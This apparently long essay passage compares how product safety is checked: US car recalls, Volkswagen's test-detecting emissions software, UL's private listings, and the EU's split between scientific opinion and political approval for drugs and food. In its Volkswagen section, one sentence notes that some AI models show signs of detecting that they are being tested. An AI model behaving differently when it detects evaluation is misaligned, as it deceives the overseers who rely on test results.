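The makers began most of these recalls themselves. By its own count, NHTSA influenced only 102 of the 891, but those 102 covered just over half the vehicles. Makers may resist the largest recalls because they cost the most, or NHTSA may focus on them.

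A recall also repairs only the cars that owners bring in or that the maker can fix with a software update. For recalls begun in each year from 2014 to 2024, the average share of vehicles repaired was between 62 and 73 percent. Most of these figures cover at least five quarters of repairs, so many of the remaining cars may never be fixed.

The agency now does this work with about a quarter fewer people. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* show the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and 590 in 2026. (The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) gives 762 for 2025.) The administration has asked for 544 in 2027, partly because it is moving some administrative work to the Department of Transportation. Spending on compliance tests has fallen too. NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) show that the compliance office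 had $14.8 million in 2024 and $12.5 million in 2025. The agency asked for $8.5 million for 2026, while seeking more for defect investigations.

The effect on investigations is unclear. NHTSA opened 38 in the year to March 2026, compared with an average of 49 a year in 2023 and 2024. But *Open for Business*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, counted 28 new investigations between mid-March and November 2025, up from 21 in the same period of 2024.

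### Why a standard has to be objective

The FDA can apply a phrase as loose as "substantial evidence" because a drug company gets the agency's answer before it sells the drug. A car maker gets no advance answer and has to predict the result of a test that the government may run months later, on a car the government chooses. If the car fails, the company faces a recall and fines. Car makers made this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit accepted it.

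NHTSA had rewritten its seat-belt standard to require passive protection, which works without any action by the occupant and in practice meant airbags. The agency wanted them because only about 20 to 30 percent of people used lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent used lap and shoulder belts together. Under the new standard, testers would crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour with dummies in the seats, and the forces on the dummies' heads and chests would have to stay below set limits.

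The Sixth Circuit ruled that NHTSA could force companies to develop technology that did not yet exist, but it struck down the agency's specification for the test dummy. NHTSA had borrowed the specification from an engineering society, whose own committee considered it only a guide. A dummy that met it could have a stiff or very flexible neck, which changed the force on its head, and its chest and skull could vary as well. If the limit on a head-injury score were 1,000, for example, the maker's dummy might record 900 and the government's 1,100 in identical crashes of identical cars, although both dummies met the specification.

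NHTSA had promised not to penalize a maker for a failed test if the agency concluded that a difference between dummies had caused it. The court called this promise "illusory", because the maker would still depend on the agency's opinion. It held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instruments rather than "the subjective opinions of human beings". It told the agency to specify a better dummy and to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time afterward.

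Judge William Miller dissented from this part of the decision. He thought that "objective" should simply mean measurable, and that Congress had applied the word to the safety standard, not to the equipment for checking it. He pointed out that the majority's definition would rule out even a test in which somebody looks at whether a dummy's arm has left the car. He also warned that the decision would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives.

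NHTSA issued detailed dummy specifications in 1973, according to the crash-test researcher Rhule, so the court's demand could be met. But the government did not require airbags in all new cars until the late 1990s. Later administrations caused more of that delay than the court did, though Miller's worry about waiting for a perfect test was reasonable.

The makers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to a human body, but the court didn't decide that question. A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, and a maker that certifies its own cars needs only repeatable results to stay within the law.

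### Type approval in Europe

A company that wants to sell a new type of car in the European Union applies to the approval authority of one member state. A testing organization designated by the authority, called a technical service, tests samples or watches the maker test them. The authority reviews the results and decides whether to approve the type. It also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the samples. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity with each car. Every other member state must accept the certificate, so approval in one country is enough for registration throughout the EU, according to EU Monitor.

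Makers can choose which authority to apply to. Authorities charge for their work, so a lenient or quick one may attract applicants from abroad, and the other countries have to admit the cars it approves. Makers have also commonly paid the technical services that test their cars. CSES's *Motor Vehicle Type-Approval Fitness Test*, a review for the European Commission, found the legal framework appropriate for its main goals. But when the European Commission (2016) proposed reforms, it acknowledged that member states differed in how strictly they applied the rules. Makers therefore had something to gain by seeking out the weakest authorities, though this doesn't prove that they did.

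### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. For years, officials in Europe and the United States measured these emissions mainly in laboratories. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds and stops, and instruments analyze the exhaust. The test would meet the Sixth Circuit's definition of objective because any competent laboratory can repeat it.

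A published pattern is also easy for software to recognize. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold American diesel cars whose engine software monitored speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test on rollers, a car speeds up and slows down, but nobody turns the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, which let Volkswagen avoid compromises in fuel use, maintenance and the life of some parts.

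The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in the US to be clean because US limits were stricter than European ones. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on the road, hoping to show Europe that diesels could be cleaner. The engineers drove the cars through cities, on highways and over hills with portable instruments on board. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by California's air regulator.

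Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's engineers tested updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 American cars. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software, most of them in Europe.

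American emissions rules, unlike American crash rules, require a maker to get a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a car. Volkswagen submitted test results and a description of the emissions controls, as every applicant does, but concealed that its software recognized the test and weakened those controls at other times. The EPA repeats some makers' tests in its own laboratory, but it used the same speed patterns, so the software would have recognized those tests too. Both the United States and Europe banned such software, but their approval tests could not reveal it.

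Independent testers following the same procedure would not have solved the problem. After-sale enforcement also did not work as it usually does for cars, because drivers notice when brakes fail but could not tell that a Jetta was emitting too much nitrogen oxide. The EPA's power to withhold approval did eventually help, as Volkswagen confessed when it could not get approval to sell the next year's cars.

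In a debate recorded by the European Parliament (2017), Commissioner Karmenu Vella said European officials had already known that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory. The gap gave them reason to be suspicious, but it did not by itself prove fraud, because the old European test was gentler than ordinary driving. Vella said "our system was not fit for purpose".

Regulators responded by making tests harder for cars to recognize. AI testing has a similar problem, because some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested. In September 2015 the EPA told car makers that it might test any car with driving patterns it had not announced. The EU added road tests with portable instruments, starting with new types of car in 2017. These tests are closer to real driving, but traffic, weather and the instruments make the results less repeatable, so the EU at first allowed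 diesels to emit 168 milligrams per kilometer on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The multiple fell to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, for new types in 2020.

### The 2018 reform

A dispute over Fiat showed why the choice of authority mattered. In 2016 German officials said that some Fiat diesels weakened their emissions controls after about 22 minutes of driving, slightly longer than the standard laboratory test, which lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, replied that they complied, and Fiat denied using illegal software. Germany could complain to the Commission but could not withdraw an Italian approval.

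Some members of the European Parliament wanted a new EU agency to oversee vehicles. According to the Council of the European Union (2017), several political groups rejected the idea because they thought it would cause delay and bureaucracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which took effect in September 2020, instead gave the Commission more power over the national system. The Commission can now test cars itself and order recalls. According to the legislative tracking site Parltrack, it can also take part in evaluations of the approval authorities and fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

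The regulation also requires member states to check cars already on the market, with at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered. On paper, that is more than three times the rate of NHTSA's vehicle tests, although a European check may cover emissions, which NHTSA does not regulate. Europe has kept prior approval while adopting the main American safeguard, checks on cars already on sale. Makers can still choose their approval authority, but a lenient one is now more likely to face questions from the Commission and other countries.

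### Which cars are safer?

Road deaths are a poor guide to which system works better. Americans are more than twice as likely as people in the EU to die on the roads, but they also drive more, and the two places differ in speeds, vehicle sizes and seat belt use.

Carol Flannagan and colleagues tried to allow for such differences in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2018). They used crash data from Europe and the United States and three statistical methods to estimate how cars built to one region's standards would perform in the other region's driving conditions. Cars that met EU standards had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, while cars that met US standards did better in rollovers. European mirrors appeared to reduce lane-change crashes, and American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see.

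The car industry funded the research during trade talks about whether each side should accept the other's standards, and the European data on injuries were limited. Makers also design cars to score well in consumer crash ratings, which are often stricter than the law, and this could hide differences between the legal systems. More importantly, European and American standards differ in content as well as in who certifies the car. A stronger roof protects people in a rollover whether the maker or the government certifies it, so the study can't show whether prior approval itself makes cars safer.

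## Underwriters Laboratories: a private laboratory whose results others enforce

In the United States, a toaster or circuit breaker can go on sale without federal approval, but its maker would struggle to sell it without a private laboratory's mark. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best known of these laboratories. UL only tests products, but inspectors, employers, insurers and shops act on its results.

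### From fire insurers to the stock exchange

In 1893 the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago was full of electric lights and new wiring, and fire insurers (underwriters) feared it would burn. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the installations. The following year he opened a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with funding from two insurers' associations, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The insurers had to pay when a building burned down, so they wanted to know which electrical goods were likely to start a fire. Merrill had $350 worth of equipment and signed his first test report on March 24, 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*.

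UL is now three organizations. UL Solutions, a for-profit company, tests and certifies products. UL Standards & Engagement writes the standards, and UL Research Institutes does research; both are nonprofits. The for-profit company took over testing and certification in 2012, and the group adopted its present names in 2022, according to Google's company profile. UL Solutions is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and its revenue first passed $3 billion in 2025 (UL Solutions, 2026).

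### How a product gets listed

Suppose a company wants a listing for a 30-amp circuit breaker, a switch that cuts off the current when a circuit carries too much. UL 489, the standard for such breakers, requires it to carry 30 amps without tripping. It must trip within an hour at 135 percent of its rating, or 40.5 amps, and within a few minutes at 200 percent. Other tests cover its insulation and mechanical endurance.

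The company sends sample breakers to the laboratory. If they pass, the laboratory lists the breaker and keeps a file describing how it is built. The company may then put the laboratory's mark on every breaker that matches the file. According to *Molded Case Circuit Breakers* (Aronstein and Carrier, 2018), an inspector visits the factory at most once every three months, compares current production with the listing and watches the company test some breakers. These visits are normally unannounced. Because the company applies the mark, the buyer relies partly on the company's word that the breaker matches the file.

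UL calls such a product "listed" and avoids the word "approved", because someone else decides whether to approve it. In the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, "approved" means acceptable to the authority in charge, usually a local inspector. The inspector also has to consider things the laboratory never sees, such as whether a listed 30-amp breaker has been connected to a wire that can safely carry only 15 amps, which is dangerous.

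The narrow meaning of "listed" can leave a buyer with little recourse. Gold, a lawyer who writes for the security industry, describes a lawsuit in which the buyer of an alarm argued that "UL listed" was false because UL should not have certified it. The court, applying New Jersey law, dismissed the fraud claims because UL had listed the alarm. According to the National Law Review, the court left open whether the buyer could sue on other grounds, such as an implied warranty.

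### Who enforces the result

Local electrical inspectors generally refuse to pass an installation that uses unlisted equipment. Large retailers often won't stock it, and insurers may ask about it. Many federal workplace rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also require employers to use only equipment that a nationally recognized testing laboratory has tested or approved, according to OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (29 CFR 1910.7)*.

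OSHA's rules once named or implied only two acceptable laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. According to OSHA, rival laboratories complained that this cost them business, and the agency opened the field to any laboratory that met its criteria. By 2020 there were 19, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, which is one of them. OSHA examines a laboratory's competence, independence and handling of complaints, and recognizes it only for particular standards and sites. It audits the laboratories, charges them fees and reviews their recognition every five years.

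OSHA thus judges the laboratories and leaves them to judge the products. The agency doesn't need engineers who understand every kind of product, but it depends on its audits to reveal a careless laboratory. In 2008 it withdrew recognition from Applied Research Laboratories after finding deficiencies in the company's testing and certification, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

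### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, Federal Pacific Electric sold a cheap line of circuit breakers called Stab-Lok, which builders put in millions of American homes. The breakers had UL listings. According to Aronstein's *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2007), Federal Pacific's employees did much of the testing for those listings in the company's own factories while a UL inspector watched.

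Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought Federal Pacific in 1979. That fall UL changed its test procedures and withdrew nearly 400 breaker labels, according to a Business Week article attached to Trotta's *Log of Meeting* (2008). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, had raised concerns about breakers. In the summer of 1980 Reliance went to court to undo its purchase and announced that Federal Pacific had apparently obtained most of its UL labels "through improper practices" (Reliance Electric (1980)).

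Reliance had a reason to make Federal Pacific look bad, because it wanted its money back, but tests by others showed that the breakers were defective. The table covers double-pole breakers, which protect large appliances such as clothes dryers. A critical failure means the breaker jammed or did not trip at 200 percent of its rating.

| Tests | Breakers tested | Failed to trip at 135 percent | Critical failures |
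|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC's own laboratory, about 1980 | 27 | 20 (74%) | 5 (19%) |
| Wright-Malta, a CPSC contractor | 122 | 62 (51%) | 12 (10%) |
| Jesse Aronstein, breakers from homes, to 2007 | 120 | 42 (35%) | 14 (12%) |

Federal Pacific objected that the breakers jammed only because Wright-Malta had switched them on and off 500 times. Before that, only 1 percent had failed at 200 percent of their rating. The objection doesn't apply to Aronstein's later tests, because his breakers had only had ordinary use in homes. But Aronstein is not impartial, since he worked on the Wright-Malta tests and has campaigned for years to have the breakers replaced. His samples also came from people who had already decided to replace their panels, some of whom may have had trouble with them.

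An honest test of even a few breakers would probably have exposed the problem. If 51 percent of breakers fail at 135 percent, the chance that five chosen at random all pass is 0.49⁵, or about 3 percent. UL said it was surprised that anyone could have fooled its inspectors. A CPSC engineer who had once worked for UL told Business Week that the manufacturer might have rigged its test equipment.

In 2002 a New Jersey court found that Federal Pacific had "knowingly and purposefully" sold breakers labeled as tested to UL standards when they had not been, according to InspectAPedia's *Federal Pacific Electric, FPE Stab Lok Electrical Panels & Circuit Breakers*. In the alarm case, by contrast, the listing was genuine and the buyer disputed UL's judgment. A 2008 settlement gave the panels' original owners $500 each, according to InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement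 notice*.

UL could withdraw its labels but couldn't remove breakers that were already installed. The CPSC confirmed that the breakers failed UL's tests, then closed its investigation in March 1983 without deciding whether they were dangerous. Reliance argued that they failed only at currents too low to overheat household wiring. The agency said it could neither accept nor refute this, and that testing the claim would cost several million dollars, when its whole budget was $34 million (CPSC (1983)). In 2011 it added a note warning readers not to mistake the closure for a finding that the breakers were safe.

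Reliance's argument was somewhat plausible for the milder failures. In government tests, the threshold for starting a fire in an insulated wall was 200 percent of the rated current, so a breaker that trips at 150 percent might still protect the wiring, but a jammed breaker gives no protection. Aronstein and Carrier add that the greater danger is in lamps, cords and appliances, which tolerate less excess current than the wiring does. They cite an estimate that the defective breakers contribute to about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. The estimate combines failure rates with national fire statistics, because fire investigators rarely establish whether a breaker worked.

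The system has weaknesses besides fraud. Aronstein and Carrier also bought new breakers from shops and websites, and three of the six brands performed badly. About half the breakers from the worst brand failed. One condominium complex had replaced its old Stab-Lok breakers with a newer brand of the same design, and 177 of the 420 replacements they tested failed. They point out that nobody systematically buys breakers at random from the normal supply chain and tests them. NHTSA does this with cars, although it tests few of them.

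### Hoverboards and a standard written in months

Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled electric scooters, were a popular gift in late 2015. Some caught fire because their lithium-ion batteries were faulty. The CPSC received reports of 52 fires in 24 states between December 1, 2015, and February 17, 2016, which destroyed two homes and a car, according to International Business Times' *Hoverboard Safety*.

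There was no safety standard for hoverboards as a whole. UL wrote one, called UL 2272, and said on February 2 that it was ready to certify hoverboards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Feds declare hoverboards lacking UL certification unsafe*. UL moved quickly by publishing an outline of investigation, a set of requirements it can issue without first going through the long process of agreeing on a full standard.

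On February 18 the CPSC's acting head of compliance, Howell (2016), urged makers, importers and retailers to ensure that their hoverboards met "currently applicable voluntary safety standards", including UL 2272. In practice the standard was hardly voluntary. The agency warned that it would detain or seize imports that didn't comply and seek recalls of those already sold, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Tells Hoverboard Companies to Comply with UL Outline* (2016). That July, companies recalled about half a million hoverboards. In a later letter, Kaye (2018), the agency repeated that it might treat any hoverboard that didn't meet the UL standard as a substantial product hazard.

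UL had set the standard, and a government agency with legal powers adopted it within weeks, without going through the public procedure for writing a federal rule. This probably prevented fires, but it also gave a private organization's new standard much of the effect of law before anyone could know how well it worked. UL 2272 covers only the battery, charger and electrical drive system. As Product Law Perspective pointed out, it was not meant to stop riders from falling off.

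The CPSC declined to treat failure to meet a UL standard as evidence of danger in 1983, but did treat it that way in 2016. The evidence of harm was much clearer in 2016 because people could see hoverboards burst into flames. The 1983 case involved circuit breakers, and when a breaker fails to trip, investigators see the burned lamp rather than the breaker's failure.

### Paid by the maker

The insurers who supported Merrill's laboratory had to pay for fires. Today manufacturers pay for the tests, the factory inspections and the right to use the mark, and can take their business elsewhere. They also have some control over what the public learns. In 1980 UL's general counsel would not confirm that UL had delisted Federal Pacific's breakers, because its relationship with a client was "proprietary".

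Defenders of private testing reply that a laboratory's reputation is its main asset. Inspectors would stop accepting a mark that often appeared on dangerous goods, and makers would then stop paying for it. This gives a laboratory a good reason to avoid scandals, but a weaker one to look for defects that nobody else is likely to notice. UL grew into a $3 billion business despite the Federal Pacific affair.

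Accreditation gives laboratories another reason to be careful, because a laboratory that loses OSHA's recognition loses much of its market. But auditors mostly examine procedures, and a laboratory can follow its procedures while a client deceives it. Competition makes it harder for a laboratory to overcharge or keep clients waiting, but it may also let a maker look for the most lenient one, as European car makers could choose among approval authorities. A common standard limits this leniency but doesn't ensure that inspectors are thorough. Having laboratories buy products from shops and publish the failure rates would address the problem more directly, even if makers still paid for the tests.

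### Certificates for AI products

UL Solutions began certifying AI products in November 2025 under UL 3115, an outline of investigation like the one for hoverboards. The outline covers uses such as detecting faults in machinery, recognizing objects and answering customers' questions, according to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. Reviewers consider whether the product is reliable and treats people fairly, how it handles personal data, and how the company manages risks and updates. The first certificates went to Qcells and Omniconn.

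UL currently assesses these products by reviewing documents that customers submit about how they built their systems, rather than by testing the products as it tests a toaster. Robert Slone, the company's chief scientist, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that it was delivering the service "entirely through document review". Elsewhere in the same interview, he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with that description. He also said that a certificate applies to a specific version and use at a particular time, and does not mean that the product is free of risk or permanently approved.

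UL Solutions also sells advice on developing AI, so it can charge a customer both for help preparing and for judging the result. Other organizations are entering the market. The IEEE Standards Association, part of a large engineering society, promoted a certification for children's AI products in October 2026 (IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026)). The following month, a private ratings firm launched a product seal based on how companies govern the AI in their products (AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026)).

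UL certifies finished products with a stated use, such as a customer service chatbot. The general-purpose model inside that chatbot might also be able to help someone attack a computer network, but reviewing the chatbot's documents would not measure that ability.

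## Drugs and food in the European Union: scientific opinion and political decision

UL lists products but leaves approval to others. European Union law divides the work similarly between public bodies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judges whether food ingredients and genetically modified crops are safe. Neither agency can authorize a product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does so after representatives of the 27 member states vote on its draft decision. Both agencies are separate from the Commission, whereas the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, is part of it.

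Legislators set the safety standards, companies produce most of the evidence, the EMA and EFSA assess it, and the Commission decides on approval. Unlike the FDA, the two agencies therefore do only the testing job, although they spend far more time judging evidence than producing it.

### From application to authorization

A company that wants to sell a new drug throughout the EU sends its trial results to the EMA. Two teams from different national regulators assess them, and the EMA's human medicines committee questions the company and adopts an opinion. The committee has 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer. After a negative opinion, the company has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. New assessors lead it and may use only data that existed when the committee gave its first opinion.

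The Commission then drafts a decision, normally in line with the opinion, and sends it to a committee of officials from the member states, who usually vote in writing. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which governs such committees, a state that neither objects nor explicitly abstains before the deadline counts as agreeing. According to the EMA, the Commission normally issues its decision 67 days after the opinion.

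A company seeking approval for a genetically modified crop applies through a national authority. Experts at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compare the crop with an ordinary variety and look for new toxins, allergens and environmental risks. After EFSA publishes its opinion, the European Commission has three months to draft a decision for member states to vote on. Food additives follow a similar route, and the Commission can ask EFSA to reassess an additive already on sale.

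### When the states can't agree

The committees decide by qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of the states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority supports it and may not adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it. Any other result is called "no opinion".

States that abstain or stay away still count in the totals, so they make it harder for either side to win. Suppose 14 states with 50 percent of the population vote for a draft, 6 states with 15 percent vote against, and 7 states with 35 percent abstain. Supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one, but they have only 52 percent of the states and half of the population, so the result is "no opinion". If the abstainers didn't count, the supporters would have 70 percent of the states and 77 percent of the population, and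 the draft would pass.

On matters of health protection, the Commission can't adopt a draft straight after a deadlock. It can amend the draft or refer it to an appeal committee, where more senior officials vote under the same rule. If they deadlock too, the Commission may adopt the draft or drop it. The states can therefore block a draft the Commission is determined to adopt only if a qualified majority votes against it.

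The Commission can't delay a decision on a controversial application indefinitely, because the company has a right to one within a reasonable time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) cites a case under earlier rules in which a court ruled against the Commission for failing to pursue an application after a deadlocked vote.

### Lecanemab

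In July 2024, the EMA's committee recommended refusing lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that slowed decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. It considered this benefit too small to outweigh the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some were serious. The risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene.

The manufacturer, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude those patients. It reanalyzed its main trial without the 274 participants who had two copies, which left 1,521. According to the EMA (2024), the results changed as follows:

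| | All patients | One or no copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening on lecanemab | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
| Brain swelling on lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small bleeds on lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

These figures imply that about a third of the treated patients with two copies had swelling, which was a good reason to exclude them. In the remaining group, 1.3 percent of patients on placebo had swelling and 6.8 percent had small bleeds. The drug therefore caused roughly eight extra cases of swelling and six extra cases of small bleeds per 100 patients, while its average benefit was about half a point. In November the committee decided that the benefit justified these risks, provided that patients had regular brain scans and doctors prescribed the drug through a controlled program.

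No new trial had taken place. Excluding the patients at highest risk improved the balance of benefits and risks, but the trial could not show how much swelling is acceptable in exchange for a half-point benefit. The scientific committee made that judgment in both July and November. During the re-examination, it also considered submissions from patients, carers and doctors about the need for treatment.

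Before deciding, the Commission asked the committee to consider safety information that had appeared since November and to check whether the conditions for limiting the risks were worded clearly enough. In February 2025 the committee replied that its opinion needed no update. On March 21 the states' representatives failed to reach a qualified majority, according to Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025). On April 7 the appeal committee also deadlocked, and the Commission authorized the drug on April 15.

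The decision followed the committee's recommendation but came 152 days after the November opinion, more than twice the usual time. In *Lecanemab*, Iacobucci (2025) reported objections from some experts that the benefits were still uncertain. The patient group Alzheimer Europe had urged the Commission to follow the scientists' advice. In *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab for the treatment of Alzheimer’s* (2025), it argued that authorization would let patients and doctors weigh the risks themselves, while each country could still decide whether to pay for the drug.

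### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide, known on labels as E171, is a coloring used in baked goods, soups and sauces. EFSA's experts reviewed it in 2016 and asked for more research, including on its effects on reproduction. In 2020 the Commission asked for another assessment. The experts examined more than 11,000 publications for it, according to *EFSA Opinion Titanium dioxide (E171)*, a page from Ireland's food safety authority.

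In 2021 the experts concluded that titanium dioxide (E171) could no longer be considered safe as a food additive. The body absorbs little of it, but the particles can accumulate, and up to half of those in E171 are less than 100 nanometers across. The experts could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, which can lead to cancer, so they could not set a safe daily intake. They had not shown that the additive had caused cancer in anyone who ate it, and the evidence for other toxic effects was inconclusive.

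EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* explains that the decision to ban the substance belonged to the Commission and the member states, not to EFSA. They agreed on a ban within weeks of EFSA's opinion, and the member states later endorsed the draft ban unanimously. The ban took full effect in August 2022.

The ban depended on a rule about the burden of proof as well as on the science. The European Commission explained that, to justify a ban in the EU, it is enough that "the safety of a food additive cannot be confirmed". A regulator that had to prove harm could have read the same studies and left the additive on sale. Great Britain's food agencies did not propose a ban and planned to keep assessing the substance, according to the law firm CMS's *Titanium Dioxide (E171)*.

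The Commission also let drug makers keep using titanium dioxide, because an immediate ban might have caused shortages of medicines, which can harm patients. Consumers lose little by comparison when a cake's coloring is replaced. EFSA had no authority to weigh the benefits of a ban against its harms, so that decision fell to the Commission. The Commission still relied on scientists at the EMA, who had analyzed how drug makers used the substance and how hard it would be to replace.

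### Genetically modified crops

Most EU authorizations of genetically modified crops let companies import them for food and animal feed but do not let farmers grow them. EFSA has repeatedly found such crops as safe as ordinary varieties, yet the member states have been deadlocked for years. According to the European Commission, by 2017 they had never reached a qualified majority for or against any draft authorization.

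The same pattern held in 2024. The table compares the committee for genetically modified food and feed with the one for human medicines, using figures from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

| Result in 2024 | Human medicines | Genetically modified food and feed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in favor | 415 | 0 |
| Majority against | 0 | 0 |
| No opinion | 0 | 10 |
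| No opinion on appeal | 0 | 10 |
| Decisions adopted by the Commission | 415 | 10 |

The ten decisions covered maize, cotton and oilseed rape, among other products. For a cotton called COT102, the first vote was on July 8 and the appeal on September 3. The Commission authorized it on October 8, so the deadlock delayed the company by three months.

General distrust of EFSA can't explain these votes. The committee that handles food additives and novel foods, which also relies on EFSA, voted in favor 104 times in 2024 and never deadlocked. Governments may object to industrial farming or to a few companies controlling seeds, or they may fear angry voters. EFSA's opinion doesn't address these concerns, because EFSA's legal task is only to assess safety.

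The European Parliament objected to seven of these authorizations in November 2024, after the Commission had adopted them. The resolutions did not cancel the authorizations. Parliament can tell the Commission that a decision exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then reconsider the decision but may keep it.

The Commission has some freedom to refuse. Under the 2011 regulation, it should avoid, as far as possible, going against a "predominant position" among the states on sensitive matters such as food safety. In 2018 the appeal committee deadlocked on 12 drafts, and the Commission adopted 11 of them, according to Parltrack. A refusal is harder to defend in court when the Commission's scientific adviser has found the product safe.

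### Who decides, and who answers for it

The split ensures that scientists write their opinion before the political decision is made, and that outsiders can compare the two. The EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), on lecanemab, runs to 342 pages. The FDA also publishes reviews of drugs it has approved, so a government can publish the science without splitting the jobs. But with the split, readers can see when the Commission departs from an opinion, and they know that the scientists did not change their findings to suit the Commission. A company also knows where to direct a complaint. Jess Ritchie could not appeal against the Bureau of Standards' report on his battery additive, but a drug company can ask the EMA to re-examine its opinion and can challenge the Commission's decision in court.

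In practice, the scientists usually decide. In the 415 votes on medicines in 2024, opposition was never strong enough to change the outcome, and the Commission's drafts normally repeat the EMA's conclusions. Even when the states deadlock, as they did over lecanemab and the crops, the scientific opinion usually prevails. The Commission can then attribute its decision to the scientists, who can reply that they only gave advice. The EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* described the committee's opinion on lecanemab as "an intermediary step", although the rest of the process depended on the judgment in that opinion.

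This is hard to avoid because of the questions the agencies are asked. Weighing a drug's benefits against its risks is plainly a value judgment. Deciding whether a food additive is safe also requires one, though it sounds more like a matter of fact. The experts who assessed titanium dioxide had to decide how much doubt was too much. Legislators could have the agencies answer narrower questions, such as how many patients a drug would harm, and leave the weighing to the Commission. The Commission would then need staff who could do it, or would have to ask the EMA again, as it did with lecanemab.

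Member states do not have to explain their votes. A government worried about the price of lecanemab could have voted against authorization, even though each country decides on prices later. A coalition government divided over genetically modified maize can abstain and let the Commission take the blame. The public has no way to know how often either happens, because the minutes record a state's position only if the state asks, and the Commission has long treated individual votes as confidential.

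In a dispute over laxative compounds in plants, this secrecy may have hidden a miscounted vote. The Commission proposed restricting the compounds after EFSA raised safety concerns, and in November 2020 it recorded 22 states in favor and 5 against. When the law firm Covington & Burling asked to see the votes in favor, the Commission refused and referred to only 21 of them, which suggested that it had counted an abstention as support. On February 5, 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such votes have no general presumption of confidentiality. According to *EU Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality for Member State Votes* (Van Vooren and Sturla, 2026), the Commission may withhold them only if it shows that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. Van Vooren and Sturla both work for Covington, which won the case. The ruling should make it easier to learn how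 a state voted, but the state still won't have to give its reasons.

In 2017 the Commission had itself proposed publishing the states' votes in the appeal committee, after they deadlocked over the herbicide glyphosate and Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker complained that "that is not democracy". The proposal would also have stopped counting abstentions and allowed a second appeal to ministers. It was never adopted, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025), a European Law Blog post by legal scholars, argues that the Commission mainly wanted to shift the blame for unpopular decisions. It proposes giving Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, a veto when the states can't agree.

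Even these critics see some value in the committees. They argue that no legislature can predict which products will become controversial, and that committee votes identify them. On this view, the 415 uneventful votes on medicines are a sign that the system works, since politicians have no reason to second-guess the dose of a routine antibiotic. The Commission also defends its power to act without a majority. It argues that legislators have already decided that companies may sell modified food if it meets the legal conditions, and that a minority of governments should not be able to undo that law by blocking every application. This argument is good for the crops but less convincing for lecanemab, because no legislator had decided how small a benefit could justify the risk of brain swelling.

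Since 2015, an EU member state has been able to keep an authorized genetically modified crop out of its fields without disputing the science. It can have the company exclude the state's territory, or it can ban the crop on grounds such as land use or farm policy. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed the same year, but the proposal was still before the legislators in 2017. An opt-out is harder to apply to food, because trucks carry animal feed across borders.

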